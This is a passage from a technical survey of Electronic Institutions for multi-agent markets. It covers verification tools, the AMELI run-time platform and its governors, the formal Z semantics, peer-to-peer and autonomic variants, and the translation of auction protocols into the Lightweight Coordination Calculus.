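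The prototype misses both faults because it checks only the structure of a scene and represents the whole scene as one agent. No agents enter or leave in the generated program, so it cannot represent an absent agent. The program also keeps the type of each message but drops the content, so it cannot test whether bids in an auction always rise. Huget and colleagues leave that test for future work, along with checking whether a given set of agents obeys an institution's rules. The claims that trans generates do not cover norms or movement between scenes.

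For these two examples, the default claims add little to ISLANDER's protocol check, which already looks for a path from every state to a final one. They mainly showed that the translation works. The translation would be more useful for checking claims that a search for paths cannot settle, such as the one about W2.

A whole market would have been difficult to model in MABLE. Wooldridge and colleagues explain that MABLE cannot start several copies of the same agent, so a market with ten identical buyers would need ten separate definitions. A MABLE system also has to be closed, with no outside input while it runs. To check an open institution, the designer would have to write agents to stand in for the unknown traders.

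Walton instead applies SPIN to MAP, a protocol language that keeps the roles and scenes of Electronic Institutions. Because MAP leaves the agents' reasoning to external procedures, the models are much smaller than those that include beliefs and intentions. Walton reports a high success rate in early tests at detecting failures, meaning unexpected interactions such as an out-of-date bid disrupting an auction.

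### What aBUILDER generates

To find out how a market behaves in use, the designer needs agents that make decisions. A specification doesn't define how agents decide, so aBUILDER generates only a skeleton, a program that can move through the institution but can't choose what to offer.

A skeleton consists of tasks and behaviours. A task controls movement between scenes, and a behaviour controls what the agent does inside one. In the example of Arcos and colleagues, the trade manager's main task contains three instructions:

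| Event | What the skeleton does |
|---|---|
| The manager leaves the entrance | goes to the meetingRoom |
| It enters the meetingRoom | starts the behaviour for that scene |
| It leaves the meetingRoom | starts another task, for running a trade |

The behaviour for a scene defines what the agent stores from the messages it receives and which messages it sends. aBUILDER uses these definitions to generate Java code that moves the agent through the scenes and starts each task and behaviour at the right point.

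The programmer still has to write the decision procedures. A buyer needs a way to value copper wire and decide how much to offer, and the trade manager needs an algorithm that matches buyers with sellers. The institution's designers write these procedures for the staff agents, while outside traders don't have to use aBUILDER.

### Trial runs in SIMDEI

SIMDEI runs the specified institution with different populations of agents. A designer could, for example, double the number of buyers in the double auction, or replace patient buyers with hasty ones, and compare the results. In *Engineering Open Multi-Agent Systems as Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, de la Cruz and colleagues, 2004), the designer revises the specification if the results differ from those expected.

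By 2008 the group was explicit that static checks were not enough. In *Electronic Institutions Development Environment*, Esteva, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2008) warn that a large population of self-interested agents can produce "unexpected chaotic behaviours" that are hard to foresee at design time. Their version of the tools can also connect SIMDEI to a simulation of the world around the institution. A bridge keeps the two simulations in step, passes values from the simulated world to SIMDEI, and turns agents' actions in the institution into actions in that world. The designer of a fish market could use this to see how prices change when a storm halves the catch.

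Skeletons alone would be useless in such a run, because the results depend on the decisions the agents make. Arcos and colleagues ask designers to make their trial agents as similar as possible to the agents that will eventually take part. But in an open system those agents are unknown, so the designer has to guess how they will behave. If all the trial agents bid honestly, the simulation won't show the effects of dishonest bidding.

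### Correct rules with bad outcomes

A market can pass every check and still work badly for its traders. Suppose a falling-price auction for a box of cod starts at 15 euros, with a reserve price of 6. The only buyers are Alice, who values the box at 12 euros, and Dan, who values it at 10.

| What the buyers do | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each is ready to bid as soon as the price falls to what the box is worth to them | Alice buys at 12 | none |
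| Alice gambles on waiting for 9, and Dan bids at 10 | Dan buys at 10 | the box goes to the buyer who values it less |
| Dan agrees by telephone to stay out, and Alice waits for the reserve price | Alice buys at 6 | the fisherman gets half as much as in the first case |

All three runs contain only permitted messages and end properly, so neither ISLANDER's checks nor the claims about ending can distinguish them. Judging the second result inefficient requires knowing what the box is worth to each buyer, and judging the third collusive requires knowing about the telephone call. The specification includes neither fact. It also omits the speed of each buyer's connection, which affects how fair the auction is in practice.

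In a simulation, the designer chooses the trial agents' valuations and strategies. A designer who suspects collusion can therefore program two buyers to collude and measure how much the seller loses. But the result holds only for the strategies tried. To prove that an auction is efficient or resists collusion, the designer would need a separate economic argument about what traders want, what they know and which agreements they can keep.

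The last of Sierra and colleagues' eight steps, checking the institution against the designer's goals, therefore relies on the designer's judgement. Their travel institution was meant to have reliable providers, safe transactions and reservations that last three days. For each goal, the designer has to decide whether some part of the institution secures it.

Staff agents can also produce a bad outcome. In the double auction, the trade manager's code contains the algorithm that matches buyers with sellers, and the printed message scheme for announcing contracts leaves the contract as an open variable. If the manager always matched favoured traders first, the scene would still permit the messages announcing their contracts.

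## Enforcing the rules at run time

AMELI enforces the rules at run time by checking each message, and each move between scenes, against the specification. These checks are needed because testing a specification cannot make agents written by outsiders follow it. AMELI interprets the specification directly, so the same software can run a fish market or a travel agency.

### Four kinds of component

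Esteva and colleagues built AMELI itself out of software agents, of four kinds:

| Component | How many | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Institution manager | one per institution | starts the institution, admits agents and creates scene executions |
| Transition manager | one per transition | sends agents on from that transition to their next scenes |
| Scene manager | one per scene execution | checks messages, runs the timeouts, and lets agents in and out |
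| Governor | one per participating agent | carries all messages between its agent and the institution, and tracks the agent's obligations |

A trader's program can communicate only with its own governor. The three kinds of manager form a private layer behind the governors. To take part, the program only has to open a communication channel, such as a network socket, so its developer can choose any programming language and design.

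Together, the components keep a record of the institution's current state, which Esteva and colleagues define as a tuple:

`Ω = ⟨Ag, Σ, T, Obl⟩`

The right-hand column below fills it in for a moment in the double-auction market when Alice is on her way to trade room 34.

| Symbol | What it records | In the double-auction market |
|---|---|---|
| Ag | Participating agents | tradeMgr, BIGWire, Alice, Carla, Dan |
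| Σ | Scene executions, each with its state, its participants and their roles, and the values recorded so far | room 34 is in w0, with tradeMgr as manager, BIGWire as buyer and Carla as seller |
| T | Transition executions: who is waiting, for which scenes and in which roles | Alice is waiting to enter room 34 as a buyer |
| Obl | Pending obligations: an agent, a message and the scene where the agent must send it | none yet |

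The details are spread across several components. The institution manager keeps a list of the participants and the scene executions. Each scene manager shares the details of its scene with the governors of the agents in it, and each governor records its agent's obligations.

### The path of a message

In the run that Esteva and colleagues monitored, the buyer BIGWire demanded 0 units at 18 euros. This broke a constraint in the specification, presumably one that requires a positive quantity. The table traces that message and, for comparison, an invented demand for 20 units at the same price.

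| Step | 0 units at 18 euros | 20 units at 18 euros |
|---|---|---|
| BIGWire sends the demand to its governor | the governor replies "agree" | the governor replies "agree" |
| The governor forwards it to the scene manager | the message fits a permitted pattern but fails the constraint | the message fits and passes the constraint |
| The scene manager updates the scene | no change | it records the new values and moves the scene to its next state |
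| The scene manager passes the message on | nobody receives it | tradeMgr's governor receives it and forwards it to tradeMgr |
| The governor reports the result to BIGWire | "failure", with the reason | "success" |

The first reply, "agree", means only that the governor has received a correctly formed request. The governor would have answered "refuse" to a malformed request and "unknown" to one it could not understand. BIGWire therefore has to wait for the second reply before it can count on its demand. It can cancel the request until AMELI processes it.

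The scene manager keeps every governor in the room up to date, but the governors don't pass everything on to the other traders. Esteva and colleagues list the events that governors report to their agents, and the list includes a change of state only when a timeout causes it. If a rival's message to the manager changes the state, a trader has to ask its governor to learn of the change.

In this design, the scene manager decides whether a message is valid. Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu's *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions* instead describes a design in which each governor keeps its own copy of the institution's state and passes on only valid messages. This spares the scene manager some work, but a governor's check is reliable only if its copy is accurate. If Alice and Dan accept the same price at the same moment, each governor may find its own agent's bid valid, and another component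 still has to decide which came first.

### The path of an agent between scenes

A change of scene involves more components than a message does. Alice's move from the meetingRoom to room 34 goes as follows:

1. Alice asks her governor to move her to the transition that leads to the trade rooms. The governor refuses if no arc in the network lets traders go there.
2. The meetingRoom's scene manager waits until the scene reaches a state in which traders may leave. It then pauses the scene and releases Alice, unless too few traders would remain.
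3. From the transition, Alice asks to enter room 34 as a buyer. The transition manager refuses if the network does not allow this, and otherwise keeps her request until the transition can let her through.
4. The transition manager notifies the scene manager of room 34. If Alice had asked for a new room, it would have notified the institution manager, which would have started a scene manager for that room.
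5. Room 34's scene manager waits for a state in which buyers may enter, pauses the scene, and admits Alice if there is room for another buyer. Her governor then gives her the current state and the list of participants, and the other governors report her arrival to their agents.

Because of these pauses, one agent's arrival or departure briefly delays every other agent in the room. A designer can limit these delays by letting agents enter and leave only between lots.

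### What AMELI blocks and what it only records

Governors can block messages but cannot force agents to send them, so AMELI handles forbidden messages differently from failures to send required ones.

| What the agent does | What AMELI does |
|---|---|
| Sends a message that the scene does not permit | rejects it and reports the failure |
| Asks for a route that is closed to its role | refuses the request |
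| Asks to leave a scene at the wrong moment | makes it wait for an exit state |
| Asks to leave the institution while still active in a scene | keeps it inside |
| Stays silent when the scene has a timeout | moves the scene on when the time is up |
| Stays silent when the scene has no timeout | waits |
| Does not pay what it owes | keeps the obligation on the agent's list |

An unpaid debt gives AMELI no message to reject, so it remains only as an entry on the governor's list.

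The monitoring tool lists the events in each scene execution, including arrivals and departures, valid and invalid messages, and timeouts. An operator can select an invalid message, such as BIGWire's demand for 0 units, to see its details. But invalid messages add nothing to the scene's context, so a buyer could send a thousand invalid bids without breaking any rule that carries a penalty. The operator would have to notice them in the monitor and decide what to do.

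Ceballos and colleagues add that the platform cannot force an agent to act, move it to another scene or terminate it, so a scene can stall when a staff agent is busy elsewhere. The existing remedy was to create a separate network of scenes, with its own staff, each time a process needed one. They considered this resource-intensive, and it did not help if an agent in the scene stopped responding.

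They proposed adding a staff agent called the Dispatcher. When a scene lacks a participant, the Dispatcher invites suitable agents and, if necessary, creates new ones up to a set limit. They tried it in a system for auditing records, where each correction scene needed an expert and the author of the record. Software agents represented both, and any of these "user agents" could take either role. The team fed in 50 records under each of three conditions:

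| | Low demand | High demand | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between new records | 40 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Maximum number of user agents | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Most scenes stalled at once | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Average time per correction scene | 30 seconds | 61 seconds | 197 seconds |

In the critical condition, the system stalled after about twelve successful evaluations. All five user agents had become experts and were waiting for authors, but the limit left no room to create an author. The scenes ended only because each had a 200-second timeout. The experiment included no run without the Dispatcher, so the figures show how it handles demand but not how much it improves on the original platform. Agents can also decline its invitations, so the basic limit remains.

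### The formal model of 2012

For several years, the AMELI software and short descriptions of it were the main guide to how an institution should run. In 2012, d'Inverno and colleagues published an operational semantics, which defines every part of an institution's state and exactly how each operation changes it. A programmer could use this semantics to build a different platform that runs institutions the same way.

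The model is written in Z, a specification notation based on set theory and first-order logic. A Z specification consists of blocks called schemas. The upper part of a schema declares variables, and the lower part contains conditions on them. In a schema for an operation, a name such as `agents` stands for a variable's value before the operation, and the same name with a prime, `agents′`, stands for its value afterwards.

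The model has fifteen operations. Agents trigger six of them, such as joining the institution, speaking, and choosing new target scenes. The infrastructure triggers the other nine, such as creating a scene execution or applying a timeout.

The operation for leaving the institution is one of the shortest. Its main conditions are:

`sid = exitId`

`ap? ∈ sceneprocesses`

`processes′ = processes \ {ap?}`

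`agents′ = agents \ {ap?.name}`

Here ap? is the process to be removed, where a process is one agent's participation in one scene. The first two lines require the scene to be the exit and the process to be in it. The last two remove the process from the institution's list of processes and its owner from the list of agents.

A further condition should stop Alice from leaving through the exit while she is still bidding in another scene. As printed, it tests whether the departing process is also in another scene, which can never be true because each process belongs to only one scene. It should test for Alice's other processes instead. D'Inverno and colleagues used type-checking tools on the model, but these cannot detect the error because both kinds of process have the same type.

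Another part of the model prevents any harm by requiring the list of agents in every state to contain exactly the owners of the listed processes. If the operation removed Alice's name while one of her processes was still bidding, the new state would break this condition, so the operation cannot take place. D'Inverno and colleagues require the infrastructure to check such conditions after every operation.

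As in AMELI, an agent can leave even if it has unpaid debts. The model has no operations for adding or removing obligations, although the 2004 version of AMELI had both. D'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that a designer would need to add these operations. Their absence makes it hard to accept the statement elsewhere in the paper that the model guarantees commitments pass properly from one scene to another.

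Programmers also have to write the check on who may take which role. The operation for requesting access authorises an agent for whatever roles it asks for, so following its schema literally would let an outsider become the auctioneer. D'Inverno and colleagues suggest that implementers refine the operation with stricter access control.

The model is not a proof that AMELI is correct. ISLANDER's files are not generated automatically from the Z specification, and there is no automatic way to prove that an institution built with the tools satisfies the model. Designers can compare an institution with the model by hand, as d'Inverno and colleagues do for a scene in which the auctioneer has a state for entering but none for leaving, which breaks one of the model's conditions.

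### What mediation costs

Every message between agents passes through AMELI. BIGWire's demand to tradeMgr would take one message if sent directly, but through AMELI it takes four: from BIGWire to its governor, to the scene manager, to tradeMgr's governor, and to tradeMgr. BIGWire also receives two replies from its governor, and the scene manager has to update the other governors in the room.

The number of components grows with the size of the market. The earlier example of three auction houses and ten buyer agents had 46 scene executions, so on AMELI it would need 46 scene managers, a governor for each buyer agent and staff member, a manager for each transition, and the institution manager.

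AMELI can spread these components over several computers if it uses JADE, a platform for communication between software agents. Esteva and colleagues rely on this for scalability. Spreading the components out should help a market with many small auctions, since their scene managers can run on different machines. It helps less with one crowded auction, where a single scene manager has to process all the bids in order.

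In *MANET*, Tampitsikas, Bromuri and Schumacher argue that using governor agents confuses infrastructure with agents. If everything in a system is a communicating agent, they say, even a simple resource that only reacts to requests has to exchange messages like a trader, and the resulting applications are "quite computationally expensive".

The objection is plausible, but they give no measurements to support it. Esteva and colleagues give none in AMELI's defence either, and the times Ceballos and colleagues report mostly reflect how long scenes waited for participants. Running the same auction with and without governors and comparing the delays would test the objection. Any added delay would matter most in fast markets. If an auction lowers the price after 200 milliseconds of silence, a 50-millisecond delay would use up a quarter of the time buyers have to respond.

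Tampitsikas and colleagues replace the governors with "institutional spaces". A space is a structure in the agents' shared environment that contains an institution's participants, norms and records. It checks each event against the norms, which agents can inspect before deciding whether to take part.

Under the system's basic rule, an event can happen in a space only if the agent has both the power and the permission to bring it about. A space therefore blocks a forbidden action much as AMELI does, even though the system is presented as one that leaves agents free to break rules and then punishes them. The main difference concerns obligations. If a buyer leaves an auction while it still owes money, the space fines it 200 credits, whereas AMELI would let it leave without a penalty.

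A space also has to examine every event, so any saving must come from reducing traffic between components. Tampitsikas and colleagues report that their software can look up a recorded value in constant time, given the object and the time interval. This describes how they index the data but does not show how long a whole auction takes.

### Trust in the operator

The arrangement that protects traders from each other also gives the operator a great deal of power. The operator's software receives all bids and decides their order. A dishonest operator could delay BIGWire's demand until a favoured rival had responded, or return a "failure" message with a false reason. BIGWire could not check the reason, because the scene manager is in the private layer.

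The monitor's log helps an auditor only if the operator has not altered it. D'Inverno and colleagues recommend the framework for markets where wrongdoing is costly and participants need a trustworthy third party. The software can apply that party's rules but cannot make the party trustworthy, so traders need assurance from outside the platform, such as an independent audit, a contract with penalties, or an operator whose business depends on its reputation.

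### From a central platform to a network of peers

De Jonge, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues describe AMELI as the core infrastructure for running institutions in *Infrastructures to engineer open environments as electronic institutions*. They also survey a version converted to run over a peer-to-peer network. Other extensions kept the core and gave people better ways to take part. D'Inverno and colleagues mention HIHEREI, which lets people use an institution through a web interface.

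Virtual institutions turn each scene into a room in a three-dimensional world. In *Socially-aware lightweight coordination infrastructures*, Esteva, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues argue that many people are reluctant to let a program spend their money, and that exchanging formal messages does not suit them. In a virtual auction room, a person controls a figure that sits among the other buyers. Software buyers have blue skin, staff agents have green skin, and a panel on the wall displays the current round. A software layer translates the person's actions into messages for AMELI and updates the room when the institution's state changes.

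These interfaces still rely on the central platform and share its drawbacks. They also add a second representation of the market, which the software has to keep consistent with the first. If the panel on the wall updates a second late, a person may bid at a price that is no longer on offer.

The peer-to-peer design changes who runs the institution. In the same paper, Esteva and colleagues concede that regulated systems usually depend on "a heavy infrastructure" that has to be running before any agent can interact. They propose to share the work among the participants' own computers, or peers. Someone who wants to auction second-hand books would start an institution as follows:

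1. The user chooses a specification and sets restrictions, such as which peers may take part and which components each of them may run.
2. The user's own peer, or another that agrees, becomes the coordinator.
3. The coordinator consults a directory called the Discovery Service to find peers that are willing to run governors and managers.
4. It asks suitable peers to take on these jobs. If too few accept, the launch fails.
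5. One peer starts the institution manager, which asks the coordinator for further components as the institution needs them.

An agent that wants to join asks the coordinator for the institution manager's address. If the manager admits the agent, it assigns the agent a governor. As in AMELI, the agent then interacts with the institution only through that governor.

This removes the need for a dedicated platform, but it also leaves traders without a single operator to hold responsible. The computer that puts Alice's bids in order might belong to a rival. Esteva and colleagues suggest certified components, restrictions on which peers may take part, and a reputation system for choosing reliable peers. A certificate can show who wrote a scene manager, but the computer's owner may still tamper with the program or switch it off.

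Failures also become harder to handle. If a peer drops out, the network can appoint a replacement, but Esteva and colleagues say only that some of the lost state can "perhaps" be recovered in some cases. An auction that lost its latest bids would have to repeat the round. The design is also not fully decentralised, since it needs the Discovery Service, which is not a peer, and one institution manager for each running institution.

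D'Inverno and colleagues note that agents in a full peer-to-peer institution would have to find each other, then negotiate the rules, then interact under them. They treat each phase as a separate institution, and acknowledge that their framework also lacks the operations for searching, inviting partners and assembling rules. Lightweight Coordination Calculus, the coordination language they compare with their own model, avoids central control by passing the protocol and its current state from agent to agent.

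### Changing the rules during a run

Loading a new file is enough to change an institution's rules between runs, but changing them while agents are trading is harder. D'Inverno and colleagues say their framework is not designed to change a protocol or add scenes during a run, although they believe it could be extended to do so. One difficulty is that the new graph may lack the state that a running scene is currently in. The software then has to determine where the conversation should continue and what happens to any bids already on record.

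Changing a number avoids this problem. Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar do this in a paper on "autonomic" Electronic Institutions, in the *Preliminary Proceedings of COIN 2007 @ DURHAM*, edited by Noriega and Padget (2007). An autonomic institution has goals of its own, which the designer writes as target ranges for values it can observe. When it misses its goals, it adjusts the parameters of its norms, such as fines, and the number of agents in each role, but it cannot invent a new norm.

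The test case is a junction of two roads without traffic signals. Cars must give way to a car on their right, and a car turning left must give way to one coming the other way. Drivers who break these rules lose points, and the institution bars those with no points left from driving. Police agents detect only some of the offences. The institution can change the number of points lost for each offence and the number of police agents to pursue a goal such as minimising accidents.

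The institution learns in two stages. Before it opens, simulations try out different settings on a collection of driver populations and identify the best settings for each. While it is running, it uses case-based reasoning, which means finding a similar past situation and reusing its solution. Each stored case contains the settings in force at the time, the resulting behaviour, and the settings that would have worked best. To compare the present situation i with a stored case j, the software calculates a distance:

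`S(i, j) = w1 · s_AEI + w2 · s_V + w3 · s_pop`

The three terms measure differences in the institution's settings, in the values used to judge its goals, and in statistics about the drivers' behaviour. The weights w1, w2 and w3 add up to one. A smaller result means a closer match. Within each term, the software divides every difference by the range of possible values. For example, if penalties can run from 0 to 10 points, penalties of 3 and 5 are 0.2 apart.

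The software first finds the stored settings closest to those now in force, then looks for the best match among only the cases with those settings. Bou and colleagues justify this by saying that the settings strongly affect behaviour. Drivers who are careful under heavy penalties may not be careful by nature, so a case recorded under light penalties would be a poor guide.

The method assumes that populations which behave alike will respond alike to new settings. Two groups of drivers might cause the same number of accidents for different reasons, one because it is reckless and the other because its programs misjudge distances. Higher penalties could deter the first group but would take points from the second without reducing its accidents. Matching cases are also easier to find in this study than in an open system with programs by many authors, because all the drivers in a population behave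 the same way.

Even changing the numbers can be unfair to participants. In their peer-to-peer paper, Esteva and colleagues argue that agents must accept the norms before they act, because otherwise they might not know the consequences of their actions, and any sanction would be unfair. A driver who entered when the penalty for an offence was two points has not clearly agreed to lose five. The designer could publish the range of possible penalties at the entrance and have governors announce each change before it takes effect. Drivers who did not accept the new penalty would also need a way to leave before it applied to them.

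## The same auction in a lower-level coordination language

The Lightweight Coordination Calculus (LCC) is a language for protocols that agents run among themselves, without a platform such as AMELI. David Robertson, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, introduced it in two 2004 conference papers, including *Multi-agent Coordination as Distributed Logic Programming*. An auction in LCC has one short program for the auctioneer and another for the buyers. Each program lists the messages to send and receive, in order, with the conditions for sending them.

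Robertson, in *Lightweight Coordination Calculus for Agent Systems* (2012), describes the original problem as coordinating agents that had not worked together before. One earlier approach was to standardise the agents' vocabularies, but in a large open system it is hard to check that everyone uses words in comparable ways. Another was to standardise message types, but this leaves too much to each agent's interpretation in complex interactions. Robertson considers work on institutions a partial answer because it specifies the interaction separately from the agents. LCC was meant to turn that specification into a program that agents could send to one another.

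### Clauses, messages and constraints

In the grammar that Joseph and colleagues give, a protocol is a set of clauses. Each clause names an agent in a role, such as a(buyer, Alice), and then, after a double colon, gives a definition of what the agent does in that role. The table lists the elements of a definition, where M is the content of a message, C is a constraint, and D1 and D2 are smaller definitions.

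| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `M ⇒ A` | send M to agent A |
| `M ⇐ A` | receive M from agent A |
| `M ⇒ A ← C` | send M to A if constraint C holds |
| `C ← M ⇐ A` | receive M from A, subject to constraint C |
| `D1 then D2` | do D1, and after it D2 |
| `D1 or D2` | do one of the two |
| `D1 par D2` | do both in parallel |
| `null ← C` | satisfy C without sending or receiving anything |

A definition can also contain an agent in a role, which means that the agent takes on that role next. If the agent already has that role, the clause starts again, which is how LCC expresses loops.

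LCC is based on the π-calculus, a mathematical theory of programs that run at the same time and communicate over named channels. Joseph and colleagues call LCC a "heavily-sugared" variant because most of its additions make the notation more convenient for describing agents and dialogues. The version they describe is asynchronous, so a sender can continue without waiting for its message to arrive.

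### An offer and an acceptance

The smallest useful protocol has two clauses. With the roles renamed, the example that Joseph and colleagues use is:

`a(seller, S) :: offer(X) ⇒ a(buyer, B) ← p(X) then accept(X) ⇐ a(buyer, B)`

`a(buyer, B) :: offer(X) ⇐ a(seller, S) then accept(X) ⇒ a(seller, S) ← q(X)`

Suppose Carla is selling a box of squid to Alice, and X is the price. Carla will not take less than 8 euros, so p(X) means X ≥ 8. Alice will not pay more than 12, so q(X) means X ≤ 12.

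| Step | Clause | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `offer(X) ⇒ a(buyer, B) ← p(X)` | seller | Carla chooses a price that satisfies p, say 10, and offers it |
| `offer(X) ⇐ a(seller, S)` | buyer | Alice receives the offer, so X is now 10 in her clause too |
| `accept(X) ⇒ a(seller, S) ← q(X)` | buyer | Alice checks 10 against q and accepts |
| `accept(X) ⇐ a(buyer, B)` | seller | Carla receives the acceptance, and both clauses are complete |

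The two agents settle on a price that suits both, and neither has to reveal its limit. If Carla offers 14 euros instead, q fails. The buyer's clause has no other branch, so Alice cannot reply and Carla waits indefinitely. To prevent this, a designer would use "or" to add a refusal to the buyer's clause, and add a matching receipt to the seller's.

An agent normally satisfies a constraint using its private knowledge and reasoning, as Alice does when she decides what squid is worth to her. Alternatively, it can use common knowledge included in the protocol as Horn clauses, the if-then rules used in the programming language Prolog. A market could use such a rule to define the total price as the price per kilogram times the weight. The agents need not adopt these rules as beliefs, and the rules last only as long as the interaction.

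In both cases, the agent itself tests the constraint, whereas an Electronic Institution's own software tests each message. This difference matters a great deal when the buyers are strangers.

### Passing the protocol along

Alice's program does not need a copy of the protocol in advance, because Carla's first message contains the protocol and the common knowledge along with the offer. Alice's program finds the clause for a buyer, fills in the names and the price, and carries out the next step. *Multi-agent Coordination as Distributed Logic Programming* adapts unfolding for this kind of coordination. In logic programming, unfolding means replacing a call to a rule with the rule's body.

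Besana and Barker write in *An Executable Calculus for Service Choreography* that this lets peers in an open system coordinate without knowing anything about an interaction beforehand. An Electronic Institution also publishes its rules, but agents have to go to the institution to use them.

If the only copy of the protocol travels with the messages, a trader could alter it before passing it on, for example by removing the buyer's right to refuse. The recipient would need some way to recognise the genuine version, such as a signature from someone it trusts. In 2012, Robertson still listed security as a subject for future work, specifically for institutions that agents share in open systems.

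### The comparison of 2006

Five people wrote the 2006 OpenKnowledge deliverable, three from the IIIA and two, including Robertson, from Edinburgh. They compared the two approaches in order to combine them.

| | Electronic Institutions | LCC |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | diagrams | a process calculus |
| Levels | scenes, and networks of scenes | one, roughly equivalent to a single scene |
| Execution | a platform runs the specification | the specification is itself a program |
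| Infrastructure | central | none |
| Range of protocols | finite-state graphs | not restricted to finite-state systems |

Joseph and colleagues consider protocols easier to construct as diagrams, and see the two levels as a way to build large protocols from small ones. They consider LCC easier to implement in real agent systems because its protocols are executable. AMELI also runs a specification without further programming, so LCC's advantage is smaller than this suggests. It removes the need for a platform like AMELI, because each agent needs only an interpreter for the language.

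The last row of the table also needs qualification. A scene has a fixed number of states, but its recorded values can represent any number of prices or bidders. LCC goes further by letting an agent start a role again partway through a clause and finish the rest of the clause afterwards. Suppose a broker who cannot supply squid asks a second broker, who asks a third, and so on. The answers must then return through the chain in reverse order. One recursive LCC clause can describe a chain of any length, whereas a single graph would need extra states for each additional broker, or recorded values in place of those states.

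This freedom makes protocols harder to check. Joseph and colleagues say that model checking can be applied to their combined language, but an exhaustive search is certain to end only if the number of states is finite. A designer who uses unlimited recursion may have to set a maximum depth before checking the protocol.

### Ambients: bounded places for conversations

To give LCC a second level, Joseph and colleagues borrowed from the ambient calculus, a theory of mobile computation by Luca Cardelli and Andrew Gordon. An ambient is a bounded place where computation happens, and it can contain other ambients. Its boundary works rather like a firewall. A process can enter an ambient, leave it, or open it, which removes the boundary.

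The rule for entering looks like this when Alice joins an auction:

`Alice[in Auction.P | Q] | Auction[R] → Auction[Alice[P | Q] | R]`

Square brackets enclose the contents of an ambient, and the vertical bar separates processes that run in parallel. Before the move, Alice is next to the auction, and her next step is to enter it. P is what she does after that, Q is whatever else is running inside her ambient, and R is what is already running in the auction. After the move, she is inside the auction, and P, Q and R are unchanged.

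The combined language, ambient LCC, maps an institution onto these places as follows:

| Electronic Institution | Ambient LCC |
|---|---|
| The whole institution | an outer ambient |
| Scene | an ambient type inside it, with the scene's states, edges and limits as values that participants can read |
| Scene execution | an instance of that type |
| Transition | another ambient, where agents wait before entering a scene |
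| Agent | an ambient of its own, containing its reasoning and private values |
| Governor | nothing |

Each instance keeps a record of its current state:

`δ = ⟨A, ρ, σ, w⟩`

Here A is the set of participating agents, ρ gives their roles, σ contains the values that messages have fixed, and w is the state of the conversation. In the middle of the bidding for box 17, A would be Bob, Alice and Dan, σ would include the price, and w would be w4.

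Nesting reproduces some of the institution's rules about movement. An agent must be inside the institution before it can enter a scene, and must leave the scene before it can leave the institution. Agents read and change the recorded values with the operations get and put.

When an agent opens an ambient in the original ambient calculus, all the contents move into the surrounding ambient. In ambient LCC, only the agents do, and the data disappear, which suits an auction that has ended. Any value needed after the scene must therefore be stored elsewhere, and Joseph and colleagues store such values, for example a buyer's credit, in the agent's own ambient. That is a poor place for a credit record in an open market, because the credit limit exists to protect sellers from the buyer, whose own program would be keeping the record.

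### From a graph to clauses

The algorithm of Joseph and colleagues turns a scene's graph into one clause for each role:

1. It requires a scene in which every edge carries one message and every agent variable belongs to one role. The designer first splits edges that carry several messages and renames variables that serve several roles.
2. For each role, it goes through the states and creates a branch for each one. The branch begins by checking that the scene is in that state.
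3. For each edge that leaves the state, it adds code to the branch. If the role is the speaker, the code tests the constraints, sends the message and updates the recorded values. If the role is the hearer, the code only receives the message. If it is neither, there is nothing to translate.
4. After the message, the agent starts its clause again and looks for the branch that fits the new state. If the new state is final, the code destroys the scene's ambient instead.
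5. If agents in the role may leave in the current state, the algorithm adds leaving as another choice.
6. It joins all the branches of a role with "or".

For the auction with rising prices, the algorithm would produce two clauses with six branches each, one for every state except the final one.

When a protocol is divided by role, every message appears in two places, and the two may not match. In Joseph and colleagues' sample translation, one role sends "a" where the other is waiting for "b", so the second agent would never receive the message. A graph avoids this mismatch because each message appears only once, on its edge, which is a good reason to draw the protocol first and let software write the clauses.

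### The bid in both notations

The edge for a bid in the rising-price auction leads from w4 to w5. The table shows the algorithm applied to the adapted scene, with a straightforward translation of the constraint. In the right-hand column, B is the buyer, X the auctioneer, G the good and P the price.

| Part of the bid | In the scene | In the buyer's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the edge leaves w4 | `get("w", "w4")` |
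| Values already fixed | !x, !good, !price | `get("x", X) ∧ get("good", G) ∧ get("price", P)` |
| Constraint | ?bid = !price | `Bid = P` |
| Message | bid(!good, ?bid), from ?y to !x | `bid(G, Bid) ⇒ a(X, auctioneer, Auction)` |
| New values | ?y, ?bid | `put("y", B) ∧ put("bid", Bid)` |
| New state | the edge enters w5 | `put("w", "w5")` |
| What comes next | the edges that leave w5 | `a(B, buyer, Auction)` |

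Put together, the branch reads:

```
get("w", "w4") then
put("w", "w5") ∧ put("y", B) ∧ put("bid", Bid)
    ← bid(G, Bid) ⇒ a(X, auctioneer, Auction)
    ← get("x", X) ∧ get("good", G) ∧ get("price", P) ∧ Bid = P
then a(B, buyer, Auction)
```

The middle three lines run from the bottom up. The buyer looks up the values and tests the constraint, sends the bid, and then records the results. The auctioneer's side is much shorter:

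```
get("w", "w4") then
bid(G, Bid) ⇐ a(B, buyer, Auction)
then a(X, auctioneer, Auction)
```

The two versions permit the same bid but assign the checking to different programs. If Alice tries to bid 10 euros after the price has risen to 12, an Electronic Institution rejects her message. In the LCC translation, Alice's program is supposed to compare her bid with the current price and not send it if they differ. If it sends the bid anyway, the auctioneer's branch accepts it. LCC's grammar allows constraints on received messages, so a designer could have the auctioneer repeat the test, but the translation algorithm does not generate that constraint.

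Joseph and colleagues also translated the auction by hand, and describe the result as only indicative. It differs from what their algorithm would produce. The buyer's clause has branches for bidding and for hearing about a sale, but none for hearing that a round has started or that the auctioneer has withdrawn the goods. The branch in which the auctioneer raises the price doesn't check the state, so, read literally, it would let the auctioneer call a new price before opening the auction.

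The generated code has a subtler timing problem. Dan's program must be in its branch for w6, the state in which Bob declares the sale, to read the message that Dan has won box 17. But Bob changes the state to w1 immediately after sending the message. If Dan's program checks the state a moment too late, it enters the branch for w1 and waits for the next round without reading the message. The code would need another rule requiring every recipient to process a message before the state changes.

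### One participant at a time holds the state

Ambient LCC has no counterpart to AMELI's scene managers, but all the agents in a scene must agree on its state. Joseph and colleagues solve this by having one participant at a time hold the scene's ambient. Only the holder may change the record of the scene's state, so two agents cannot move the scene to different states at once.

The holder also does a scene manager's other work, such as deciding who may enter or leave. When it finishes speaking, it can pass the ambient to another agent that wants to speak.

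In the auction, the holder could change as follows:

| Event | Holder afterwards | State afterwards |
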